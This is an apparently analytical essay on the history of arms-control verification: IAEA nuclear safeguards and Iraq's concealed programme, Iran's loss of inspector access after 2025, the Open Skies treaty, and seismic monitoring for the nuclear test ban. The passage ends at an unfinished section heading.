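The 4 kg may not actually be missing. Plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and nobody can weigh a powder or sample a liquid perfectly. If the errors in all these measurements typically add up to 3 kg (a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent of receipts), a gap of 4 kg is unremarkable.

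Inspectors need some idea of how large a gap would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. If inspectors in the example investigated any gap above 6 kg, they would raise a false alarm about one year in 40 and notice the theft of 8 kg about three times in four.

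Accounting for plutonium works less well as plants get bigger. If a plant handled ten times as much plutonium and the errors grew in proportion, inspectors would need a threshold of 60 kg to keep false alarms equally rare. They would then detect a loss of 8 kg only about 4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they would raise a false alarm. This is one reason inspectors do not rely on accounts alone.

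Seals and cameras cover part of the gap because they can show that plutonium has stayed where it was, though they don't measure it. An inspector who has measured a container can fix a numbered seal to it, and doesn't need to measure it again if the seal is intact on the next visit. A camera over a pond of used fuel records whether anyone has lifted fuel out. Mayhew and colleagues note that the model agreement explicitly provided for such methods.

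The agency also has to notice missing material in time. Its traditional "timeliness goals" depend on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. They allow one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel (which is dangerously radioactive and needs reprocessing), and a year for uranium that would need further enrichment. These goals help determine how often inspectors visit.

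The system could reveal problems at a declared plant. Pakistan's reactor at Karachi at first ran on fuel from Canada, so the IAEA knew how much uranium arrived. When Pakistan started making its own fuel, inspectors could no longer tell how much went into the reactor. In September 1981 the director general told the board that he could not verify that fuel was staying in peaceful use at Karachi or at a reactor in India. Both governments eventually accepted extra measures. But even careful accounting could not detect material that had never been recorded.

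### What Iraq kept out of the accounts

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor there before it started up, saying that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium. The Iraqi government apparently began its secret weapons programme that year.

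Inspectors normally visited Iraq's Tuwaitha site twice a year and went to four of its 85 structures: the two research reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel plant. A high bank of earth hid much of the rest of the site, where some of the most important weapons work took place. Iraq also had the right to reject any inspector who seemed too curious.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with exceptional powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in at least three ways, using large electromagnets, gas centrifuges and chemical separation. The United States had used the electromagnetic method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient. Iraq had also been working on the design of the bomb itself. By an unofficial French estimate, the nuclear programme employed about 20,000 people at more than 30 sites and would have cost an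 industrialised country about $15 billion.

It is unclear how close Iraq was to building a bomb. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for one within 12 to 18 months. A group of American, Russian, British and French weapon designers who studied the captured documents in 1992 reportedly thought Iraq was at least three years from a crude weapon. The designers' estimate is probably better, since they could draw on more documents and producing the material was only part of building a bomb.

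Iraq's nuclear material accounts, which inspectors had checked, were correct almost to the end. Iraq had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium, but none of its declared weapons-usable uranium was missing. It had also built a parallel programme that used almost none of the declared material. On 18 July 1991 the IAEA's board found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state.

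Even the uranium Iraq had declared was less secure than it looked. Iraq held more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but no single reactor had that much, and the IAEA based the number of inspections on the amount at each reactor. In 1995 it emerged that during the Gulf crisis the government had planned to seize all the uranium right after an inspection and make one bomb. Fischer calls the plan implausible. Still, if the IAEA had used the country's total, it would have inspected at least four times a year and noticed a seizure within three months instead of six.

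Because of the same way of counting, most inspectors went to places where nobody suspected anything. In 1991 they spent about 3,000 person-days in the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons. This made sense because those countries had far more material, and an agency that inspected only governments it distrusted would soon lose their cooperation. But it meant a state could keep inspectors away by declaring little.

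The agency does not deserve all the blame, because national intelligence services, which had satellites and spies, apparently missed most of Iraq's programme too. Fischer suggests that Western governments' support for Iraq in its war with Iran may have helped the programme go unnoticed.

### From checking accounts to searching

In July 1991 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the board that to find hidden sites, inspectors would need information about where to look (including intelligence from governments), the right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's support if a state refused. By early 1992 the board had confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites and agreed that the agency could use intelligence from governments.

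North Korea tested all this within months. In May 1992 it sent the IAEA its first declaration, which listed a reprocessing plant and less than 100 grams of plutonium that the government said it had extracted in a single operation in 1990. Another element, americium, slowly builds up in plutonium after it is purified, so analysts can estimate when it was purified. The IAEA's analyses pointed to several operations, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two buildings that looked like nuclear waste stores and that someone had tried to disguise by planting trees.

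Blix demanded to see these sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the board declared it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The crisis ended in October 1994 with a deal between North Korea and the United States. The deal froze the known plants but put off access to the two sites for at least five years. It later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

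The best candidate for the year safeguards matured is 1992. Thirty years after its first inspection, the agency detected a serious lie about plutonium. The inspectors caught the lie at a declared plant and never established whether the hidden amount was grams or kilograms. But they had learned something a government wanted to conceal, which they had not done in Iraq before the war.

Environmental sampling, which the IAEA began using in Iraq, also relied on laboratory analysis. A plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses fuel sheds tiny particles, however carefully its staff clean it. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, or collect water and soil, and a laboratory measures the proportions of different isotopes (forms of the same element with different weights). If a government declares that a plant enriches uranium to 5 per cent and a particle turns out to be 60 per cent enriched, either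 the declaration is wrong or the particle came from somewhere else and the government has to explain it. A single stray particle can ruin a result, so the IAEA built a clean laboratory for this work, which it finished in 1995.

Blix collected the reforms into Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and the two years it had to produce proposals. In 1995 the board approved the measures that the agency could take under existing agreements. The rest needed new legal authority, in the form of an Additional Protocol to each state's agreement. Some European governments objected that inspectors might pick up commercial secrets, that searching buildings without nuclear material might be unconstitutional, and that only responsible states would sign. They also complained again that the nuclear powers would escape the requirements. A committee needed 55 meetings to settle the text, and the board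 approved it on 15 May 1997.

A state that adopts the protocol has to tell the agency much more, including what every building on a nuclear site is for and which factories make parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors can then visit those places, usually at a day's notice, and take samples, though the host can use managed access to protect secrets. On paper, the agency already had a broader right to go anywhere through special inspections. But requesting a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, as the North Korean case had shown, while inspectors can routinely ask to see a building under the protocol. Baker found that inspectors visit suspect sites much more often where the protocol applies, because it is politically easier to ask.

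Uptake of the Additional Protocol has been slow because the NPT requires its members to accept safeguards but not the protocol. By the mid-2020s about 140 states had one in force. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, which all have significant nuclear programmes, were among those that did not. The European objection that mainly responsible states would sign has proved partly right, although other governments can learn something from a refusal. Uptake of the original safeguards was also slow. At the end of 1996, 63 NPT members still had no basic safeguards agreement, although very few of them had anything to inspect.

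### What inspectors could have done earlier

Most of what the IAEA lacked in Iraq already existed.

| Way of finding hidden work | Available from | First use by the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Entering other buildings at a declared site | The first inspections | Routine only under the protocol of 1997 |
| Demanding access to an undeclared site | 1971, in the model agreement | 1993, in North Korea, without success |
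| Governments' satellite photographs and other intelligence | By the early 1970s, for the superpowers | 1991, in Iraq |
| Analysing traces in dust and water | Partly before 1991 | 1991, in Iraq |

Technology significantly delayed only the last of these. Air forces had been collecting radioactive debris from nuclear tests since the 1940s, so the principle was old, but finding and measuring single particles required better instruments and a laboratory clean enough to use them. The agency might have had a cruder version in the 1980s if its members had asked for one and let inspectors collect samples beyond the agreed points.

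Before 1991, governments did not want to trust the IAEA with their intelligence, because sharing it might expose a spy or show how much a satellite could see. Without that intelligence or satellites of its own, the agency could make little use of its right to special inspections. Fischer points out that a low flight over Tuwaitha would have revealed how much was going on behind the earth bank.

Inspectors needed no technology to gain access to the other 81 structures. States had refused that access in 1971, partly out of distrust, because they wanted to protect their secrets, and partly for political reasons, because they resented a burden that the nuclear powers did not share. With the powers of the later protocol, inspectors in the 1980s could have asked what those buildings were for and gone to look, and they might well have found something at Tuwaitha. They seem less likely to have found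 the enrichment plants elsewhere in Iraq, which the intelligence services had also missed, although the largest plants would probably have been visible from space once running.

The negotiators of 1971 may have been right not to demand routine access to undeclared buildings. If they had, West Germany and Japan, two of the countries the superpowers most wanted in the treaty, might have stayed out. A system that most industrial states accepted was probably worth more than a stricter one without them. The committee of 1970 wrote its text in nine months and the committee of 1996 took about ten, but it took 20 years for governments to want the second text, and they did so only after events in Iraq showed what the first one missed.

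### Iran without inspectors

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose what they have learned. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but did not ratify it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for some years, most recently under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in 2021. The basic safeguards agreement remained in force, and inspectors kept visiting declared plants.

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to the key facilities since then, and that there were further strikes in a second war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors seem to have reached some other sites between the wars. Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that inspectors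 had had virtually no access to any nuclear facility for six months.

An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 did not change this. Grossi said it required Iran to admit inspectors and, according to Pandey (2026) in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, dismissed the dispute over access as a "war of words". But Iran maintained that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant access immediately, calling this its legal obligation (Al-Monitor).

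In September, Iran's government told the agency that normal safeguards were "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). In November, its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Press TV is Iranian state media, and a government with something to hide would say the same, but Iran's concern about inspections may also be genuine. An inspector who established which uranium stores had survived would also reveal to Iran's enemies what was left to bomb, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.

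The gap will be hard to close even if Iran opens its sites. Every material balance begins with a stock that inspectors have measured, and they have not been able to measure Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025. They would have to establish a new starting figure at bomb-damaged plants and judge from records and samples whether any material had left in the meantime.

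## Why did Open Skies need 47 years to make its first flight?

Iran's government now faces the danger that inspection would give an enemy a list of targets, and the same danger was central to the first argument about Open Skies. On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of all their military installations and then photograph each other's from the air. He said this would remove the fear of surprise attack. It would also have helped the American bomber force, which lacked accurate information about Soviet targets. *Open Skies*, a study for UNIDIR (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), finds it plausible that Eisenhower expected a refusal.

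Khrushchev refused because he considered the flights espionage. In public, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, gave other reasons: both countries were so large that they could hide anything, and the plan left out forces stationed abroad, which mostly meant American bases. In October the United States offered to include its overseas bases, but the Soviets still refused.

| Date | Step | Years since July 1955 |
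|---|---|---|
| 21 July 1955 | Eisenhower makes his offer | 0 |
| 12 May 1989 | President George Bush revives the idea | 33.8 |
| February 1990 | Negotiations open in Ottawa | 34.6 |
| April to May 1990 | A second conference, in Budapest, ends without a treaty | 34.8 |
| September 1991 | Talks resume in Vienna | 36.1 |
| 24 March 1992 | Ministers sign the treaty in Helsinki | 36.7 |
| 1 January 2002 | The treaty enters into force | 46.4 |
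| 5 to 9 August 2002 | The first treaty flights take place | 47.0 |

The United States soon got its photographs without Soviet consent. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a history for the US Defense Department, counts 24 flights by U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The United States began using reconnaissance satellites that year. Washington then had little to gain from flights by agreement, and Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, liked military openness even less than Khrushchev had.

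By 1989 Gorbachev's government had accepted inspectors on the ground, and Bush wanted to find out how far its new openness went. He also wanted to regain the initiative from Gorbachev, whose arms control proposals were attracting more attention than his own. His staff first planned an agreement between the two superpowers, but the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, persuaded Bush to include their allies. American officials worried that the flights would open the whole of the United States to foreign observers for the first time, but they concluded that the country could safely accept about one Warsaw Pact flight a week, given enough notice.

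### Better cameras or more territory

Foreign ministers had kept 11 and 12 May 1990 free for a signing ceremony. When the Budapest conference ended on 10 May, the delegations still disagreed about sensor quality, whose aircraft to use, which areas to close to flights and who would get the photographs.

The Western states wanted a long list of sensors, including infrared scanners and devices to sample the air and measure gravity. The Soviet Union would accept only cameras and a radar with a resolution of ten metres, too coarse to show a vehicle. Clear and Block report that NATO wanted cameras able to distinguish objects 15 centimetres apart, while the Soviet side would go no finer than 30. The treaty limited resolution to 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. After the treaty was signed, its commission defined camera resolution in a way that made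 30 centimetres equivalent to about 60 by the usual measure, which disappointed many participants. Analysts could still tell a tank from a truck, but generally not one model of tank from another.

The argument over whose aircraft to use had begun in the Stockholm talks of 1984 to 1986, when Soviet delegates warned that a foreign inspector's plane could carry hidden intelligence equipment. The Stockholm Document left the two sides to agree on an aircraft for each inspection. In the Open Skies talks, the Soviet military insisted on the "taxi option", which lets the host require the visitors to use the host's aircraft. The Americans insisted in return that this aircraft carry every permitted sensor, working at the full resolution the treaty allowed.

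The Soviet Union also wanted to close some areas for national security and to keep aircraft at least 10,000 metres above nuclear plants, chemical plants and cities. Even its allies would not support closed areas. The Soviets eventually opened their whole territory in exchange for the taxi option. Dunay and colleagues credit this bargain to James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze in 1990, while Clear and Block write that the Soviets conceded in November 1991 and the Americans accepted the taxi option in January 1992. The ministers may have agreed on the outline long before their delegations formally accepted it. Under the treaty, a host can restrict flights only for safety, and aircraft must stay ten kilometres from the border of any non-member state.

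The Soviet Union wanted every member to have equal access to the photographs. The American negotiator John Hawes objected that this would help countries improve their camouflage. The treaty lets any member buy a copy of any photograph.

Moscow got most of what it wanted on resolution, aircraft and data, while the West gained access to all Soviet territory. This resembles managed access, except that the host protects its secrets by limiting how much detail visitors can see, and it cannot close any area to keep it secret.

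Politics determined when the two sides could make this bargain. Talks stopped for 16 months after Budapest while governments dealt with German unification, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Just before signing the conventional forces treaty in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns to places that the treaty's inspectors could not visit, mostly beyond the Urals. This gave states without satellites a new reason to want flights over Siberia. In August 1991, a coup against Gorbachev failed. Soviet delegates arrived in Vienna the next month without new instructions, but they were so sure of getting them that they began discussing compromises. Ministers signed the Open Skies treaty less than seven months later.

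### From notice to negative

A treaty flight goes through these steps:

1. **Quota.** Each member must accept a set number of flights a year and may make up to the same number itself. The figure was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal, with a cap of 75 per cent for the first three years.
2. **Notice.** The visitors announce their arrival at least 72 hours ahead. The host replies within 24 hours and says whether it will supply the aircraft.
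3. **Inspection.** If the visitors bring their own aircraft, the host's specialists examine it and its sensors. Covers, which crews can remove only from outside the plane, prevent photography on the way in.
4. **Flight plan.** The visitors hand over their route. The host can ask for limited changes and has at least 24 hours before take-off.
5. **Flight.** Escorts from the host country travel on board. The aircraft may not circle over one spot, and the visitors have 96 hours from arrival to finish. They may not transmit images to the ground, so nobody can use them to aim an immediate attack.
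6. **Film.** Technicians develop and copy the film, and both sides keep a set. Every member receives a report of the flight and can order the photographs.

Each aircraft also needs a certificate that its cameras are no sharper than the treaty allows. A camera sees finer detail the lower it flies, so the certificate sets a minimum altitude. The crew photographs a target on the ground painted with pairs of black bars, each pair narrower than the last. Ten inspectors from different countries judge which is the narrowest pair they can still see as separate, and the examiners discard the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight. Leaving out a correction for contrast, the rule is:

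minimum altitude = test altitude × (30 cm ÷ width of the narrowest bars seen as separate)

A camera that could separate 20-centimetre bars from 1,000 metres had to stay above 1,500 metres. Minimum altitudes ranged from about 850 to 11,000 metres. A good camera could therefore be a handicap, because the plane had to stay above clouds that it could have flown under with a worse one. Britain fitted its camera with a filter that blurred the picture so that the plane could fly lower.

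### About 350 rehearsals

Canada and Hungary held the first trial flight in January 1990, a month before the Ottawa conference, when a Canadian aircraft flew over Hungary. They held another over Canada in January 1992. Nine days after the signing ceremony in Helsinki, a plane from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg flew over Poland. By the end of 2001 the signatories had made about 350 trial flights over one another, and 42 more involving other states.

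The trial flights covered places that no earlier agreement had opened to foreign aerial inspection. Crews flew over Russian missile silos, the White House and the space shuttle's launch site. In June 1999, while the United States was assembling forces for Kosovo, a Russian team flew over American bases in Germany. The 64 missions flown that year were 39 per cent of the number the treaty's initial quotas would have allowed.

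They also revealed practical problems. The radar images showed so little that some participants doubted they were worth the cost. A flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic there for about an hour and a half. At a rehearsal for certification in 2001, using a German and a French target led to minimum altitudes that differed by 20 per cent, because the bars on the two targets were spaced differently.

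The trial flights closely resembled flights under the treaty, but hosts could decline any flight and did exclude some airspace. Only the states taking part in a flight received the photographs.

### Three missing ratifications

The treaty could take effect only after 20 states had ratified it, including all those with large quotas. By mid-1995, 22 states had ratified it, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had not, and the others waited another six years for them.

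Ukraine's parliament failed to approve the treaty in 1996 and 1998. Some officials feared espionage, but Dunay and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle. Ukraine also worried about the cost of preparing its airfields and that it could not afford all the flights it was entitled to make, although the treaty did not oblige it to make any. Ukraine ratified the treaty in March 2000.

President Boris Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Russian parliament, the Duma, in September 1994. Many officers opposed it because they remembered the U-2, but the long deadlock between Yeltsin and the Duma was a more serious obstacle. The United States did not press hard because it cared more about Russia ratifying a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The Duma approved Open Skies in April 2001, more than a year after Yeltsin had resigned. A note for its members estimated that the flights would supply 6 to 7 per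 cent of all the information Russia collected, and suggested that Russia could earn money by leasing its aircraft to other treaty members. Belarus ratified the treaty after Russia, and it took effect on 1 January 2002.

Camera technology did not cause the delay. The U-2 was taking useful photographs within a year of Eisenhower's offer, and the treaty's film cameras used old technology. The difficult technical task was proving that a camera was no better than the treaty allowed. The commission began writing rules for this in April 1992 and had years to finish them while parliaments delayed ratification. Members could also start flying without a full set of sensors.

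Certification took most of the seven months between entry into force and the first flights. It might have taken longer if Russia had ratified in 1995, when the commission was still drafting its guidance. In the week of 5 August 2002, a Russian team flew over Britain and a Ukrainian team over Hungary.

### Digital cameras and refused flights

Around 1990 Moscow opposed digital sensors because its own were inferior. The treaty allowed video cameras, which left a way to introduce digital ones later, but any new type of sensor needed the commission's unanimous approval. Digital cameras for aircraft were on sale by 2000, yet Russia did not ask to use digital sensors on its Tu-154 aircraft until 2016.

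By then the objections came from Washington. Some Pentagon officials questioned Russia's plan to upgrade to digital sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), and its 2017 update reported the same doubts. Critics feared that Russia would gather more precise intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, replies that such upgrades mostly replace film and add no new capability. The 30-centimetre resolution limit applied to both film and digital images, so the critics' case was weak on resolution. But digital images are easier to process and search, which may have been a real advantage.

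Disputes over access did more damage. Russia refused flights close to the parts of Georgia it controlled. It treated these areas as independent states, which let it invoke the treaty's ten-kilometre rule on the borders of non-members. In February 2016 Russia complained that Turkey had refused a flight near Syria and over NATO air bases. In September 2019 Russia stopped American and Canadian observers from flying over a large military exercise, the kind of activity the treaty was meant to make less alarming.

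The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave, citing Russian violations, and left on 22 November. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would follow, saying the remaining members could not guarantee that they would keep their photographs from the United States. Moscow had demanded data sharing in 1990 and now gave it as its reason for leaving. The treaty still has 32 members, but most of them had joined mainly to observe Russia.

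### What could an aircraft see that a satellite could not?

Both superpowers had good satellites when Bush revived the idea, so the flights had to offer something satellites didn't. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* points out that flights let countries without satellites take part in collecting information. In 2004 the best commercial satellites could distinguish details of about 60 centimetres, which was half as sharp as the treaty's cameras, and none could match the treaty's infrared scanners. Aircraft can also fly under cloud and arrive at times that nobody can predict from an orbit.

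Supporters of Open Skies cared at least as much about consent. The Canadian foreign minister Joe Clark remarked that no country can stop a satellite. A country therefore doesn't show its intentions by being photographed from space, but a government that invites foreign officers to fly over its bases has chosen to be open. Both sides then have the same photographs and can argue from the same evidence.

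Sceptics reply that a host with 24 hours' notice of the route can hide anything that moves. American satellites were sharper than the treaty's cameras and gave no such warning. Commercial satellites were improving too, and in 2004 Dunay and colleagues expected one to overtake the treaty's radar soon. The first allocation of flights also suggests that members wanted information about one country more than general confidence. They claimed 28 of the 31 flights that Russia and Belarus had to accept and reserved the other three for Sweden and Finland. Nobody had a flight over Iceland or Portugal.

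*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, gives Open Skies 36 points out of 100 for the intensity of its verification, against 54 for the INF Treaty. The Open Skies score is above the paper's average for treaties on high-risk weapons, mainly because the treaty gave deep access and an automatic right to inspect. But the score measures the treaty's rules, not whether its flights found anything. Open Skies also cannot easily meet the test for a mature regime, because it limited no weapons and so no hidden stockpile could have violated it. Its photographs did help members check compliance with other agreements.

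The sceptics were probably right that the flights added little to what the United States could learn from its satellites. Ukraine had more to lose, and it opposed the American withdrawal because it feared that Russia would restrict flights further. Russia's withdrawal took effect in December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine. American satellites could still watch the Russian forces gathering near the border, but Ukraine and the other members had lost their right to fly over Russia.

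## What happened when the instruments came first, and when the political decision did?

Open Skies crews had flown about 350 practice flights before the last parliaments ratified the treaty and it took effect. Seismologists have been preparing even longer to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They began in earnest in 1959 and had a worldwide network running by 1995, but the test ban treaty is still not in force. In other cases, leaders decided suddenly and inspectors followed within weeks.

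Comparing the two groups gives a rough natural experiment on whether instruments or political will held inspection back. It is rough because the test ban was a bargain among many governments, including rival nuclear powers, while each fast case involved one weaker country under heavy pressure. The fast cases also relied on the slow ones, since most of their inspectors came from agencies that had taken decades to build.

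### Project Vela and the Norwegian arrays

After the Geneva experts' agreement of 1958 ran into trouble, an American panel proposed a large research programme in seismology. Eisenhower's government gave the work to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) as Project Vela, which also included satellites to detect explosions in space. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says the seismic part, Vela Uniform, had cost about $450 million by 1970. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that ARPA helped fund, so they are describing their own achievements.

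Vela Uniform first set up 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. They greatly advanced the study of earthquakes, but single stations could not detect and identify small underground tests well enough. Researchers turned to arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each sensor at a slightly different moment. If a computer shifts the recordings to line up the wave and adds them, the signal from N sensors grows N times, while background noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, grows only about √N times. An array of 25 sensors can therefore make the signal up to five times stronger relative to the noise. The time shifts also show which direction the wave came from.

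ARPA built an array of 525 sensors in Montana and then paid for another in southern Norway, where the rock carried signals from Soviet tests well. In 1976 it cut the Norwegian array from 22 groups of sensors to seven. NORSAR's staff used some of the spare equipment to try a much smaller array, a few kilometres across. A computer could use the direction of a wave and the delay between its faster and slower parts to estimate where a nearby event had happened, which had previously taken several stations around the event. With six sensors, its estimates were typically 30 kilometres from the position given by the whole Nordic network, which was itself uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres or more.

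In December 1988 the small array, by then enlarged, and its bigger neighbour automatically detected a 0.2-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The Geneva experts of 1958 had designed their network around explosions of five kilotons. But detecting a seismic wave is easier than proving that a bomb caused it, and the small array's location received signals from this test site unusually well.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

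A national research programme could improve the instruments but could not make other governments trust the results. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left an expert meeting in July 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a standing group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which met regularly for the next 20 years. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) adds that non-nuclear and non-aligned states had insisted on the group, partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests.

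The group had to work out which stations a monitoring system would use, how they would exchange data, and what data centres would do with it. It did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea, so governments could send scientists even if they disagreed about a ban. By March 1978 the group had a basic design in which more than 50 stations would send brief readings of every event over the World Meteorological Organization's communications network, and full recordings only on request. Telex lines then carried about 80 bits a second, far too little to send full recordings routinely.

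The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Who took part | What they exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Brief readings | 3 |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Readings and full recordings | 4 |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | More than 50 countries | Continuous data from the main stations | 1 |

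The first trial revealed problems with equipment and common standards. The second showed that the final system should have a single data centre. The third was effectively a working prototype. Its centre in Arlington, Virginia, located 99,212 events in five years. Scientists from many countries came to help run the centre, and several later worked on the permanent system.

Daley cites the GSE as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, but he warns that it took two decades. Much of that time was political delay. Until 1986 the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and Soviet experts had not attended workshops outside Geneva for years. In July 1986, under Gorbachev, the Soviet ambassador proposed exchanging full digital recordings. By March 1989 the group had redesigned its system, and the third trial was running less than six years later.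 Six years is a better measure than 20 of how long the technical work took, although the group needed its earlier experience and better computers than those of 1976 to work that quickly.

### Two explosions to settle an argument

The technical work for the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went much faster. The experiment concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it. Some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit, because its tests produced such strong seismic waves.

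Geology explained much of the difference. The relatively young rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the old, stable rock in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Using the Nevada scale for Soviet explosions would therefore overestimate their size. But the two governments had no explosion at the Soviet site whose size they both accepted, so they could not agree on a correction.

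In 1987, experts from US and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed on two experiments in which each side would measure the other's nuclear explosion at the test site. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the idea at their December 1987 summit. About eight months later, on 17 August 1988, the first explosion took place in Nevada. The second took place at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

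The United States wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The NORSAR account shows how misleading distant measurements could be. The Nevada and Kazakhstan explosions were of similar size, but the small Norwegian array recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for Nevada and 6.9 for Kazakhstan. Each unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger, so the Soviet waves seemed about 60 times larger after allowing for distance. The array's unusually good reception from Kazakhstan probably accounted for some of the gap.

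The experiment helped the two sides agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The dispute might have been settled without the experiment. In 1987 NORSAR's researchers had found that a different kind of seismic wave gave more consistent estimates, and they believe their method helped end the dispute. Officials probably found explosions that both sides had measured more persuasive than a new calculation, even a correct one.

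Better measurement did not yet bring a complete test ban closer. In its statement on the day of the Nevada explosion, held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said that as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons "we must continue to test". The administration was using the instruments to confirm the size of tests it intended to continue.

### How much time the preparation saved

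The political obstacle weakened when the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain stopped in 1992. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. Two years and eight months later, on 10 September 1996, the UN General Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature two weeks after that.

The treaty's monitoring system uses four kinds of sensor, but the experts had prepared thoroughly only for the seismic ones. Seismic stations listen for underground explosions, radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four, largely because of the GSE. As the group's scientific secretary,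 he had a stake in that judgement, but the negotiations support it. The list of 50 main seismic stations came largely from the third trial, and the negotiators could adopt the trial's data centre almost unchanged.

Countries shared little knowledge of the other three methods. A group of experts began work on the whole system in late 1994 and first had to establish what each method could do. Even so, the negotiators had agreed on nearly all of the system by May 1996, when the last big dispute about the data centre ended. If they could design three unfamiliar networks in about a year and a half, they could probably have designed the seismic one without the GSE's preparation in not much more time. That preparation therefore seems to have shortened the bargaining by a year or two at most.

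The preparation saved more time in building a working system. It took five years and ten months to get from the redesign of March 1989 to a running prototype in January 1995. If the experts had started the same work when negotiations opened, they would have finished in late 1999. Instead they had the prototype a year after the opening, so the preparation saved nearly five years. The saving would be smaller if an urgent, well-funded project using the better computers of 1994 had worked faster, as it might have. This estimate covers only the seismic network and its data centre, not the treaty as a whole.

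The preparation also meant that people at the talks already knew each other. Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the design of the network, had belonged to the GSE since 1976. Under him, the experts drew up six options for the network and set out which explosions each could detect. He also explained the political consequences of each option to delegations with few scientists. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva throughout and had campaigned for a test ban, thinks this openness helped to take politics out of the disagreements.

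The hardest disputes over the network were mostly not about seismology:

- China wanted satellites and sensors for electromagnetic pulses. Most governments thought a dedicated satellite system cost too much, and China eventually gave way.
- The United States wanted the data centre to pass on its data with very little analysis. Most delegations objected, because only a few rich states could have interpreted it, and the centre now filters the data for everyone.
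- In January 1996 Russia suddenly demanded more stations close to the test sites of the nuclear powers. In the end, the negotiators moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another in Kazakhstan nearer to China.

On-site inspections were far more contentious than the network, perhaps partly because the GSE had not worked on them. But governments also feared that inspectors might be spies, and a host's own seismic station poses much less of that risk. The difference is therefore weak evidence about the value of preparation.

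### A working network without a treaty

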